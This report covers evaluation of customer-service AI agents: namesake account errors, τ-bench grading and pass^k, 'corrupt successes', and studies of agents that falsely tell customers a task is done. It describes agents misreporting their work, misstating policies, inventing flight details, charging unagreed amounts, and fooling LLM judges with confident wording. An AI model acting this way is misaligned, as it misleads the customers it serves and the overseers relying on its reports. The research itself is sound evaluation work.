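The newest models did little better with this lookup. Claude Opus 5.5 changed the wrong account in 11 of 40 conversations, and GPT-6.1 sol did so in 7. In the earlier tests, the search gave a count of extra records and both models opened all of them, but this lookup gave no count. Raising the reasoning effort of an earlier model, gpt-oss-120b, hardly helped either.

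Returning every match greatly reduced the number of wrong changes but created a privacy problem. To find the right account, agents usually opened both profiles, and in nearly a third of conversations they revealed something about the namesake. Hiding part of the house number stopped most agents from opening the wrong profile. But they then asked the customer to choose between, for example, "7** Park Avenue" and "2** Elm Street", which revealed the namesake's street.

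Asking the customer did not always lead to the right account, because a question helps only if the answer can tell the two accounts apart. In a version of the test where the customer had not been told their street, agents with the full list changed the wrong account in 86 conversations. The agent had first raised a doubt about the account in 67 of these, and the customer's answer pointed to the wrong account in 64 of those 67. The simulated customer had no email address, so when an agent listed two, the customer often picked one. Real customers usually know their email address, so this problem may be smaller in practice.

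Requiring stronger proof of identity can prevent almost all tasks from being completed. In one variation, the lookup warned that other customers might match, and the shop's policy then required a detail such as an email address in addition to a name and zip code. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol made no wrong changes under this policy. But when the researchers applied it to customers without a namesake, the number of completed tasks fell from 67 to 2 out of 80.

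The street check avoids these problems by comparing the accounts on the server:

1. The agent searches by name and zip code.
2. If two customers match, the server returns an error that asks for a street address. It does not return either account.
3. The agent asks the customer for their street and searches again.
4. The server compares the answer with the stored addresses and returns an account only if exactly one matches.

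This design makes a wrong change or a leak impossible when the customer is truthful, so the zeros in the table are expected. The useful result is that the extra question did not reduce the completion rate, which was 66.5% with a namesake and 66.0% without one. No earlier agent fell more than six points below its rate without a namesake. With a namesake, Opus 5.5 completed 35 of 40 tasks, down from 36 without one, and GPT-6.1 sol completed 29, down from 31.

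The street check tells the agent which detail to ask for and also hides both accounts until the customer gives it. The researchers did not test whether instructing the agent to ask for the street would work as well if it could still see the full list. Such an instruction might prevent most wrong changes, but the agent would still have access to the namesake's data.

### How common the hidden match is

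The retail test shows what happens when two customers share a name and zip code, but not how often they do. The researchers also examined 418 lookup tools, mostly from agent toolkits and from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to software. Of those that limit the number of results, 40% gave no sign that more records might exist. In most of these cases, the service did report whether there were more records, but the code connecting it to the agent dropped that information. For example, the payment company Stripe marks incomplete lists with `has_more`, but its `list_customers` tool for agents leaves this out.

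However, nearly all of these tools return at least ten records, so they would show both Sophia Silvas. Only four of the 418 clearly returned just the first of several possible matches, and three of those were in benchmarks. These figures are rough because the researchers chose the servers by hand and a language model did most of the classification. They suggest that a lookup as bad as the one in the retail test is rare in published tools. The survey does not cover private booking systems, whose lookups may be better or worse.

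### What a street address does not prove

The street check finds the account that matches what the customer says, but it doesn't prove who the customer is. Anyone who has seen a parcel label knows the name, zip code and street. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a real service would also need authentication. US rules for telephone companies, published in eCFR's *Privacy of Customer Information* (2017), class a home address as "readily available biographical information", along with a date of birth or a mother's maiden name. A company may not rely on such information to authenticate a customer before giving them online access to protected account data. These rules don't apply to online shops, but an address is weak proof of identity there too. The check also asks for a street only when several customers match, so a name and zip code are enough if the name is unusual.

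Honest customers can fail the check too. Someone who has moved may give a new address that the shop has not stored, and a person who books for a relative may not know the street. A father and son with the same name at the same address would both match, so the server would return neither account. The shop would then need another detail, such as an email address or order number, or a member of staff to take over. Zhao and colleagues tested none of these situations, as they ran the street check only with simulated customers whose instructions contained the street exactly as the shop had stored it.

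## Grading an agent by the final state of the database

Zhao and colleagues could count wrong changes because they knew which account each conversation should have changed. Their online shop comes from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks released in June 2024 by Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. τ-bench grades an agent by checking whether the database matches the correct one after the conversation, a method called final-state grading. AI developers often quote the scores as evidence that a model can handle orders and bookings.

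### One retail task

Every task has a database, a written policy, and tools that read or write records. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. According to *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and its agent has six tools for reading and seven for writing; the airline has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and its agent has six tools of each type.

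In an invented retail task of the usual form, the simulated customer's instructions give her name, Nora Lind, and her zip code. A black desk lamp she ordered is too dim, and she wants to exchange it for the brightest model. If black is out of stock, she will take white. She also wants to know what the exchange costs.

1. Nora writes that she wants to exchange a lamp. The agent asks for her name and zip code, because the policy requires it to identify customers first.
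2. The agent looks up her account and finds the order, which has the status `delivered`. The policy allows exchanges only for delivered orders.
3. The agent looks up the lamp. The brightest model is out of stock in black, and the white one costs $8 more.
4. The agent explains this, names the card it would charge, and asks for a yes.
5. Nora agrees. The agent makes one write call with the order number, the old item, the new item and the payment method.
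6. Nora has no other request, and the conversation ends.

The grading program now takes a fresh copy of the original database, carries out the write in the answer key, and compares the result with the database the agent left. The task also requires the agent to tell the customer about the $8, so the program searches the agent's messages for it. The agent passes only if the databases match and the $8 appears in the messages. If it chose the wrong lamp, charged another card or made the exchange twice, it fails the whole task.

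### How this differs from scoring slots

Joint goal accuracy penalizes a system for a wrong date at every turn until the system corrects it. Final-state grading does not penalize the mistake if the agent fixes it before writing anything to the database. The simulated customer can also answer the agent's questions, unlike the users in recorded conversations.

Final-state grading also catches errors that slot scores miss. An agent can fill every slot correctly and then update the wrong row, break a rule about refunds or never make the change. The table booked for the wrong Friday would fail, and because the comparison covers the whole database, so would a change to another customer's order.

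Grading by final state detects a wrong booking only because someone wrote down the correct one in advance. A restaurant has no list of correct bookings to check against, so the method can estimate how often an agent makes silent errors in a test but cannot catch one in real use. It also largely ignores what the agent reads from the database. If an agent gives a customer the wrong delivery date, the database doesn't change, and the search for required facts can catch the error only if the task's author listed the correct date.

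### Succeeding every time

A customer-service agent handles similar requests many times a day, so τ-bench also measures pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k separate attempts.

Suppose the agent succeeds on one task with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent. The probability of $k$ successes in a row is then $p^k$. A test does not reveal $p$, only that the agent succeeded in $c$ of $n$ trials. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of those trials, and $\binom{c}{k}$ of these picks contain only successes. The share of all-success picks estimates $p^k$, and averaging it over $T$ tasks gives

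$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\binom{c_t}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The estimate is unbiased because any given $k$ trials all succeed with probability $p^k$. Raising the observed success rate to the power $k$ would overestimate $p^k$ on average. For an agent with three successes in four trials and $k = 2$, the formula gives 3/6 = 0.50, while $0.75^2$ is about 0.56. When $k = n$, a task counts as 1 if every trial succeeded and 0 otherwise.

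A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can test several versions and keep the best. In customer service, a customer can't discard an attempt in which the agent cancelled their order by mistake.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models four times on each retail and airline task. GPT-5 did best:

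| GPT-5 | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single attempt | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Success in all four attempts (pass^4) | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Success in all four if every task were equally hard | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Success in at least one of four (pass@4) | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The third row is $0.79^4$ and $0.60^4$. The measured figures are much higher, so failures cluster in particular tasks. If $p$ is the pass rate on each task, the average of $p^4$ is always at least the fourth power of the average $p$, and the gap grows as the tasks differ more in difficulty. If GPT-5 either always passed or always failed each airline task, pass^4 would equal the single-attempt rate of 0.60.

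Of the 50 airline tasks, GPT-5 passed 22 in all four attempts and failed 13 in all four. On the other 15, it succeeded in 32 of 60 attempts. A developer can find the 13 consistent failures by testing each task once, and could send such requests to staff. The 15 tasks with mixed results are more dangerous, because testing each one once before launch would miss the problem in about half of them.

Failures also clustered on particular tasks in 2024. GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt and about 25% in all eight attempts. If every task were equally difficult, the expected figure for all eight would be 2%. Part of the clustering may come from the benchmark rather than the models, since a correct agent fails every time when the answer key is wrong.

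### From a shop to a bank

In the original tasks, the customer can only talk. In June 2025, Barres and colleagues introduced a version called τ², which added a telephone company and gave the simulated customer a simulated phone. If the customer has no mobile data, the agent can enable roaming on the account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. The agent therefore has to explain what to do and interpret what the customer reports back.

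τ²-bench changed how the tasks are made and graded. A program combines small faults, such as airplane mode being on, into 2,285 tasks, of which the standard test uses 114. The program confirms that each task's listed solution fixes the problem, and only at the last step. Grading tests conditions such as "service is connected" instead of comparing whole databases. An agent can therefore pass with any steps that get the phone working, but grading could miss an unwanted change that none of the conditions cover.

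Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 49% of these tasks and GPT-4.1 passed 34%. Success rates were around 20 percentage points higher when the agent controlled the phone itself instead of instructing a customer, so guiding the customer through the steps was a large part of the difficulty.

In March 2026, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added banking tasks, tests of spoken conversations, and fixes to the older tasks. Harbor's *tau3-bench*, a package for running the test, lists 375 tasks in all. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking tasks, in which the agent has to find its instructions in 698 documents. The agent starts with 14 tools and can use 51 more only after finding them in the documents. A task requires an average of 18.6 documents and 9.52 tool calls.

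In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card. The rules for that card, together with its transaction history, require the agent to cancel it instead. An agent that froze the card would fail the task, even though the customer would probably be satisfied with the conversation.

The best result at release was 25.52%, from GPT-5.2, and no model scored above 13.40% on pass^4. Even when the prompt included the necessary documents, the best score was only 39.69%, from Claude Opus 4.5. Some models also settled on an early guess about what the customer wanted instead of asking.

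Scores on the bank test have since doubled. A later Sierra report put the remaining headroom at about 63 percentage points, which implies a best score near 37%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. It has replaced the bank test in its main index with another benchmark, so models released after the change may have no comparable score.

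Results also vary widely between domains. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists the developer's own scores for Kolibri-1, an Aleph Alpha model listed in October 2026: 94.7% on telephone company tasks, 76.7% on airline tasks, 69.9% on shop tasks and 38.1% on bank tasks. Good models now get similar scores on the telephone tasks, which were hard in mid-2025, but a high score on them is little evidence of how the same model would handle a disputed card payment.

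### Passing by doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the original airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

The silent agent benefited from tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, because the correct outcome is an unchanged database. By doing nothing, it gets the same grade on these tasks as an agent that follows the policy and refuses the request. Its pass^8 would also be 38%, since it does the same thing every time. A high pass^k therefore shows that an agent gets the same grade repeatedly, which is useful only to the extent that the grade reflects good performance.

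A fair baseline for an original airline score is therefore 38%, not zero. Later grading can be somewhat stricter. In at least one forbidden-request task that Cao and colleagues describe, the agent also had to look up the customer's profile, which a silent agent would not do.

Searching an agent's reply for required facts can also let wrong answers through. Zhu and colleagues point out that a text match can miss a "not" in front of the matched words, and that an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. In the lamp task, an agent that wrote "the difference is $8, or perhaps $12" would satisfy a simple search for the right amount.

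### Wrong answer keys and what Sierra repaired

Cuadron and colleagues, who also developed the SABER method for checking changes before an agent makes them, audited the 50 original airline tasks and found errors in 24, including incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues compared results with and without the faulty tasks. Without them, the agents' accuracy was markedly higher and their confidence matched their success more closely, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and correct look overconfident.

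For τ³, Sierra corrected expected actions and resolved ambiguities in the airline, retail and telephone tasks, and tightened the grading criteria. Many of the corrections came from outside Sierra, notably from Amazon's τ²-Bench Verified project. Several came from Anthropic, whose models the benchmark ranks. Sierra's announcement does not mention the tasks that a silent agent passes. Because of the changes, scores from before March 2026 are not directly comparable with later ones, even on tasks with the same names.

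Contamination can also distort scores. Princeton removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

A harder problem for final-state grading is that a request can have more than one good outcome. Cao and colleagues describe a simulated customer, Sophia Taylor, who wants to cancel a basic economy ticket because of a family emergency. GPT-5 correctly refuses to cancel the ticket, change its date or add insurance after booking. It then offers a new booking for $186, which the policy allows, and she accepts. The answer key contains no new booking, so if GPT-5 had made the booking, the final databases would have differed and the agent would have failed.

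GPT-5 passed anyway, by accident. The program playing the customer, Sophia, put the marker that ends the conversation in the same message as her "yes", so the agent never got a turn to book her flight.

### Customers played by a language model

Simulated customers often make errors like this one. Barres and colleagues found that the simulator made errors in 40% of retail conversations, and critical errors in 12%. At the telephone company, where the simulated phone limits what the customer can do, the rates were 16% and 6%. A critical error rate of 12% is large compared with GPT-5's failure rate of 21% in retail, although the two figures come from different sets of conversations. Errors by the simulated customer probably cause some of the failures that count against agents.

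Even an error-free simulator differs from a real customer. Its goal is fully written out, it never leaves early, and it loses no money if the agent charges the wrong card. In the banking test, fixed rules determine some of its replies. For instance, after the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer says that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. This tests whether the agent adapts to new information, but real customers also bring surprises that the test's author didn't think of, and they may catch mistakes that a scripted customer accepts.

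### Consistency and accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues examined whether newer models are also more reliable, using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran the 26 sound airline tasks five times each, along with GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as web research. For each task, they calculated the consistency of the outcome from the share of successful runs, $\hat{p}$:

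$$C = (2\hat{p} - 1)^2.$$

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. A four-to-one split in either direction scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. Unlike pass^k, this measure gives the top score to an agent that always fails, because its results are predictable, even though they are of no use to the customer.

Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence, improved only slightly over the 24 months. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and almost absent on GAIA. Consistency was a particular weakness, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more between runs.

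The results page *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows that accuracy and consistency are only loosely connected. The most consistent agent overall is also very accurate, with 83.1% of runs successful and an outcome consistency of 0.77. But an agent with 80.8% accuracy has a consistency of only 0.65, below the 0.69 of an agent with 32.1% accuracy. If all tasks were equally hard, the 80.8% agent would be more consistent, because its success rate is further from one half. Its failures must be less concentrated in particular tasks, which makes them harder to find in testing. With only 26 tasks, small differences between agents mean little.

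Consistency has therefore lagged behind accuracy, but some other aspects of reliability have improved. Recent models broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, where their most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. When asked after each airline task how confident they were, recent models were generally better than older ones at rating their successes above their failures. This is encouraging, given that GPT-4's stated confidence was a poor guide to which slots were wrong. Most models also coped well with tools that failed openly, but many were still sensitive to how their instructions were worded.

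### When a pass hides a broken rule

Another simulated customer in Cao and colleagues' tests, Aarav Garcia, wanted to move a trip from Atlanta to Philadelphia to the following day. Kimi-K2-Thinking put him on the correct flights in the correct cabin and passed. Unlike the booking for the wrong Friday, this record was correct, but the model had told him the second flight left at 5:00 PM when the lookup result gave 23:00.

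Cao and colleagues call this a corrupt success, a task graded as successful although the agent broke a required rule or misinformed the user on the way. They look for it with four consistency checks:

- **Policy compliance** compares the agent's actions with the written rules.
- **Policy faithfulness** compares what the agent tells the customer about the rules with the rules themselves.
- **Execution consistency** compares the actions the agent reports with those it carried out. Reporting a change that never happened, or false success, fails this check.
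- **Data faithfulness** compares the prices, dates and other details in the agent's messages with the results of its lookups.

Two further checks cover whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. Each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let $U$ be the ordinary grade and $I_1, \dots, I_6$ the six checks. The stricter grade is

$$U' = U \times I_1 \times I_2 \times \cdots \times I_6,$$

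so one violation turns a success into a failure. The table compares the two grades. The shares of corrupt successes for Kimi follow from the rounded success rates.

| Model and domain | Success | Success without violations | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | pass^4 without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
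| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Between 27% and 78% of the graded successes were corrupt, and pass^4 fell to between 2% and 24%. Mistral beat Kimi in retail on the ordinary grade but lost to it on the stricter one, so a company that chose a model by its success rate could have picked the one more likely to mislead its customers.

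Violations are also less concentrated in particular tasks than ordinary failures. On the ordinary grade, GPT-5 passed some attempts and failed others on 34% of retail tasks. On the stricter grade, this rose to 63%, because it completed 87% of the tasks properly at least once but only 24% every time. Sending the hardest types of request to staff would therefore prevent many ordinary failures but fewer violations, which can happen on tasks the agent usually handles well.

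A violation can cause harm outside the conversation. One customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but transferred her to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member. It still passed the test because it had not changed the database. The colleague might have trusted the note and granted compensation she was not entitled to.

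Other violations concerned money. In one of Mistral's runs, the customer agreed to pay $69 and the agent charged $209. In another, the agent gave a total of $282 when the lookup results implied $542. If a charge matches the answer key, a final-state check cannot detect that the customer never agreed to it, though the customer could notice it later on a card statement.

The models failed in different ways in the airline runs. GPT-5's largest group of violations, at 35.1%, was actions or decisions that broke the policy. Misstatements of the policy made up 47.8% of Kimi's violations, including a "48-hour free cancellation window" that did not exist. Mistral's largest group, at 28.4%, was false data such as invented flight details. A safeguard that compares prices in messages with lookup results would help Mistral a great deal and GPT-5 very little.

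### How far to trust the judge

Software can compare two databases exactly, but deciding whether an agent misdescribed a refund rule takes some interpretation. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge and gave it the policy, the correct solution and the full transcript. GPT-5 was also one of the three models under test, so it may have been more lenient towards answers in its own style. The researchers did not compare it with a different judge.

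The researchers checked the errors the judge reported. Of 150 randomly chosen assessments, people confirmed 134, or 89.3%. For two types of error that involve an unnecessary or forbidden action, a program compared the agent's actions with the expected ones and confirmed about 90%. The researchers also read all 131 airline runs that the judge had classed as corrupt successes and agreed with 124 of them. Removing the seven false alarms lowers the corrupt share of airline successes from about 27% to 25% for GPT-5 and from 78% to about 75% for Mistral.

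The simulator caused some of the problems in these runs. Both of GPT-5's false alarms came from the test environment, as did four of Mistral's 14 failures of execution consistency. In those four, the conversation ended before the agent could act. In Sophia Taylor's case, the judge objected that GPT-5 had never made the booking, but that was the simulator's fault. The run was still a corrupt success, because GPT-5 had earlier transferred her to a human agent after she had said she would accept a transfer "under no circumstances".

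The stricter grade also ignores how serious a violation is. It counts an unnecessary transfer to staff the same as a forbidden cancellation, so a corrupt share of 27% does not mean that 27% of successes would have harmed a customer. The true corrupt share could be higher, because the detailed reading covered only runs that the judge had flagged, and nobody measured how many violations the judge missed.

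## Agents that report a success the database does not show

In a false success, the agent fails the task but tells the customer that the task is done. This differs from a corrupt success, which leaves the right data in the database but breaks a rule in the process. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that announces an updated reservation and a $686 refund, neither of which is in the database. The customer has no reason to call back, and the conversation looks successful to the airline. The error may go unnoticed until the refund fails to appear on a card statement.

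To find out how often this happens, Advani examined 9,876 graded conversations from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench. Eight models produced them, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents passed the task in 8,146 conversations and failed it in 1,730.

### Sorting the failures by their last message

A program sorted the 1,730 failures by searching the agent's last message in each for phrases from two lists. The first list contains claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set". The second contains admissions, such as "I cannot", "I am sorry", "shall I proceed" and the announcement of a transfer to a human. A message with only claims counted as a false success and one with only admissions as an honest failure. Messages with both or neither counted as ambiguous.

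The method is crude. It counts "It has been a pleasure" as a claim of completion but treats "I am sorry for the wait, your refund has been processed" as ambiguous. Advani tested it by having 200 of the conversations labelled by hand, 100 from each of the two clear groups. The human labels matched the program's for 92 of the false successes and 91 of the honest failures. This check left out the ambiguous group, about a fifth of all failures.

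| | Airline | Retail | Telephone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Failed tasks | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| False successes, share of failures | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| Honest failures, share of failures | 38% | 28% | 79% |
| Ambiguous, share of failures | 17% | 24% | 18% |
| False successes, share of all conversations | 9.8% | 10.4% | 0.4% |

The last row is calculated from the others (for the airline, 0.45 × 393 / 1,797). About one in ten airline and retail conversations ended in a false success. The share of confirmations that are false is a little higher, at about 12% if every successful conversation in these two domains also ended with a confirmation.

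The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with the two Claude models at 30% to 35%. A model with a high share may still mislead few customers if it rarely fails. The figures also pool the three domains, so a model that fails mostly on telephone tasks looks better than one that fails mostly on shop tasks. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in its false successes this reasoning tended to contain arguments that the change should have worked rather than a check of whether it had.

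### What a failed grade proves

A failed grade may mean that the agent made the wrong change to the database rather than no change. In the lamp exchange described earlier, an agent that ordered the wrong lamp and wrote "your exchange has been submitted" would be right that it had submitted an exchange, but wrong to imply that it was the one the user requested.

The agent may even have made the right change. If it exchanged the right lamp but never mentioned the $8, it would still fail, and its accurate closing message would count as a false success. A mistake in the answer key would have the same effect.

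Advani's rates do not separate missing writes from wrong ones, and the hand-checking covered how the agent closed the conversation, not what it had changed. The agent therefore probably announced a change and made none in fewer than 45% of failures. The distinction matters for prevention because a program can detect a missing write from the log of tool calls, but detecting a wrong write also requires information about what the customer wanted.

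### Agents that record their own result

Advani's second test uses the `success` or `fail` that an agent writes in a database field when it finishes, rather than phrases. The tasks come from AppWorld, which simulates personal apps such as those for payments, music and shopping, and uses a program to check the resulting data. Two of the four agent designs in the published results never wrote `fail`, so Advani used only the other two. These agents wrote `success` in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had an entry.

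That percentage leaves out 1,042 runs in which the same two designs stopped without writing anything. Counting these as failures without a false claim lowers the share to 49%, close to the airline and retail figures. All 454 reports of failure were correct, but 1,425 of the 2,014 reports of success (71%) were wrong.

The models in this test, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old and weak by current standards, so the rates are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. In the logs, a long series of reads was among the best predictors of a false report, which suggests that many of the agents had changed nothing in the database.

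### Why the telephone company had so few

If the telephone company's agent says that mobile data is working again, the simulated customer can check the phone and object if it isn't. Advani only hypothesizes that this independent check reduces false successes, because the data include just one domain where the customer can make such a check, with 15 false successes.

The phrase lists suit refunds and orders better than repaired connections, but this is not the main reason for the low rate. Even if every ambiguous telephone failure were a false success, the share would be only 21%. The type of failure may matter more. A shop agent can choose the wrong lamp and treat the exchange as successful. In a failed telephone task, the connection is usually still broken, and the customer keeps telling the agent so. The customer's reports may therefore help by informing the agent of the failure rather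 than by exposing a false claim.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) provides some evidence from telephone tasks without a customer. The agent controls the phone itself and signals when it is done. One model failed 63 of the 114 tasks. In one run, an agent signalled completion when the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps, although the task required at least 200 Mbps. This fits Advani's hypothesis, but the signal also ends the run, so sending it is not quite the same as making a false statement to a customer.

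### Language models as judges

Companies have no answer key for their real conversations, so they often look for false successes with an LLM judge, a language model that reads the conversation and decides whether the agent did its task. Advani compared such judges with simple text classifiers by AUROC, called AUC above. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success.

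Five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, evaluated the conversations under several prompts. The best result was 0.640, from Sonnet with the agent's closing message removed. Giving Sonnet the task's full specification, including the list of expected actions, produced 0.632.

Advani argues that confident language misleads the judges. Three of them, scoring completeness from 0 to 1, rated conversations with completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than honest failures, whether or not the task had succeeded. In a small experiment that supports this, GPT-4o rewrote honest closing messages as confident confirmations and left the tool calls unchanged. The rewriting reversed the verdicts of two judges, GPT-4o and Sonnet, in 11 of 45 cases each.

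Confident wording is probably only part of the problem, since removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.576 to 0.640. When an agent makes the wrong change, the rest of the conversation can also look normal, with a valid tool call, a reply of "success" and a satisfied customer. A judge that misreads the request the same way the agent did will miss the error.

Advani also reports that judges reached only 0.54 on AppWorld, but this figure is weak evidence against them. That test compared false successes with honest failures, and the judges had to say whether the task was complete. A perfect judge would answer "no" for both groups and score about 0.5.

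### A classifier that counts words

The classifier counts words and pairs of words in the agent's closing message and gives more weight to those that are rare across conversations. It learns from graded examples which of them tend to appear when an agent falsely reports success. On tasks that did not appear in its training data, it scored 0.825, and a simpler linear version scored 0.849. The classifier takes about a millisecond per conversation, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

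Advani then supposed that staff could review only the most suspicious conversations:

| Share reviewed | False successes found by classifier | Classifier flags that were right | False successes found by best judge | Judge flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

At a 10% review rate, half the classifier's flags were false alarms. The comparison with the judge is not quite fair, because the two worked on different mixtures of conversations. The share of false successes in each test set follows from the table:

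$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{share reviewed} \times \text{share of flags that were right}}{\text{share of false successes found}}$$

The share of conversations that are false successes works out to 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%, for the classifier and 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%, for the judge. At 45%, even a perfect monitor that flags 10% of conversations can find only 22% of the false successes. At 7%, if the judge still flagged 10% of conversations and kept the same ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate, it would find about 16% of the false successes, still far below the classifier's 72%.

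Some of the classifier's 0.83 may reflect the topic of the conversation rather than signs of a false claim, and this advantage is harder to correct for. The 7% matches the full collection, in which 44% of the successes but hardly any of the false successes came from the telephone company. A program that only recognized telephone conversations and called them safe would reach an AUROC of about 0.71. The judges could gain less from recognizing the topic because their test set was balanced across domains.

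The classifier also loses accuracy in a new domain. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on shop conversations, or the reverse, its average score was 0.67, and the linear version's was 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the linear version's score to between 0.79 and 0.83. If one conversation in ten contains a false success, a company would have to check about 1,000 conversations by hand to find 100 of them.

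### Judges that check each step

A judge can do much better with precise instructions. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk and inserted single errors into correct runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model told to check every step flagged all 200 faulty runs in which the error left the final reply unchanged, and none of the 100 correct runs.

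The same judge was poor at checking what the agent told the customer. In some runs, the reply ended with an invented promise, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription had come up in the conversation. The judge caught one of the four invented promises all 8 times, but the other three only once in 42 runs.

Mohammadi also used the Qwen model as the agent in 60 conversations. It stopped too early in 13 of them, and the step-checking judge missed 7 of these. In all 7, the agent had looked up the order, done nothing further, and written a reply that sounded like a solution. The result comes from only one small model judging its own work, but the missed cases closely resemble Advani's false successes.

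Errors that a judge detects can still pass an automatic release check. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand in 220 generated test conversations. In 114 of them, the judge wrote a note describing a problem with the cart or the order confirmation, but it scored 113 of these under "brand voice" because its scoring sheet had no category for such errors. The release check did not use the judge's scores and passed all 220 conversations. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, none of which the release check had flagged.

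### False claims by newer models

Newer models still report failures as successes, though some do so less often than their predecessors. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) counted false claims on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. They first reran the grading program on the saved output so that grading errors would not count as false claims.

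| Model | Failed tasks | Failures reported as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 16 (47%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51 | 32 (63%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35 | 11 (31%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 24 | 14 (58%) |

With so few tasks, only the drop between the two GPT models is clearly larger than chance would explain. Fable 5.1 passed more tasks than Opus 5 but reported a larger share of its failures as successes, so a more capable model does not necessarily give more accurate reports.

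In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review collections of files. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, and in 52.8% of those runs it explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything. Agents that made this false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. On the longer cases in *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act on behalf of patients, 233 of 717 clear claims of completion (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome. The comparable figure for Advani's airline and retail conversations is the 12% estimated above.

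The evidence from customer service is more encouraging, but it comes from the telephone tasks, where false successes were already rare. Wang and colleagues told agents to end each message with a label for the stage of the task, and compared the label with the state of the simulated systems. While work was unfinished, GPT-6 Astra gave the right label at all 726 points checked, so it never declared a task complete too early. Once the task was complete, it gave the right label only 48.1% of the time, and every wrong label named an earlier stage. Such an error might leave a customer waiting for something that has already happened, which is usually less harmful than telling them that unfinished work is done.

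Small changes in the situation can bring false reports back. In scripted tasks with nine other model set-ups, agents wrongly reported completion in 6.2% of cases. When Wang and colleagues removed the tool for the last step and assigned that step to another system, the rate rose to 64.4%, although the step had not been done. A booking agent that relies on a separate payments system to issue refunds is in much the same position.

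### Reading the record back

Judges and classifiers look for signs of an error in the text. A more direct check is to read the record from the database after each write and compare it with the intended change. If the agent books a table for five on 11 December, code can fetch the new booking and check the date, time and party size before the customer gets a confirmation.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a check of this kind for a software issue tracker. After each change, the system fetches the issue again and reads its title, text, status, labels and assignees. In 100 trials, the system's decisions always agreed with a separate reading of the database.

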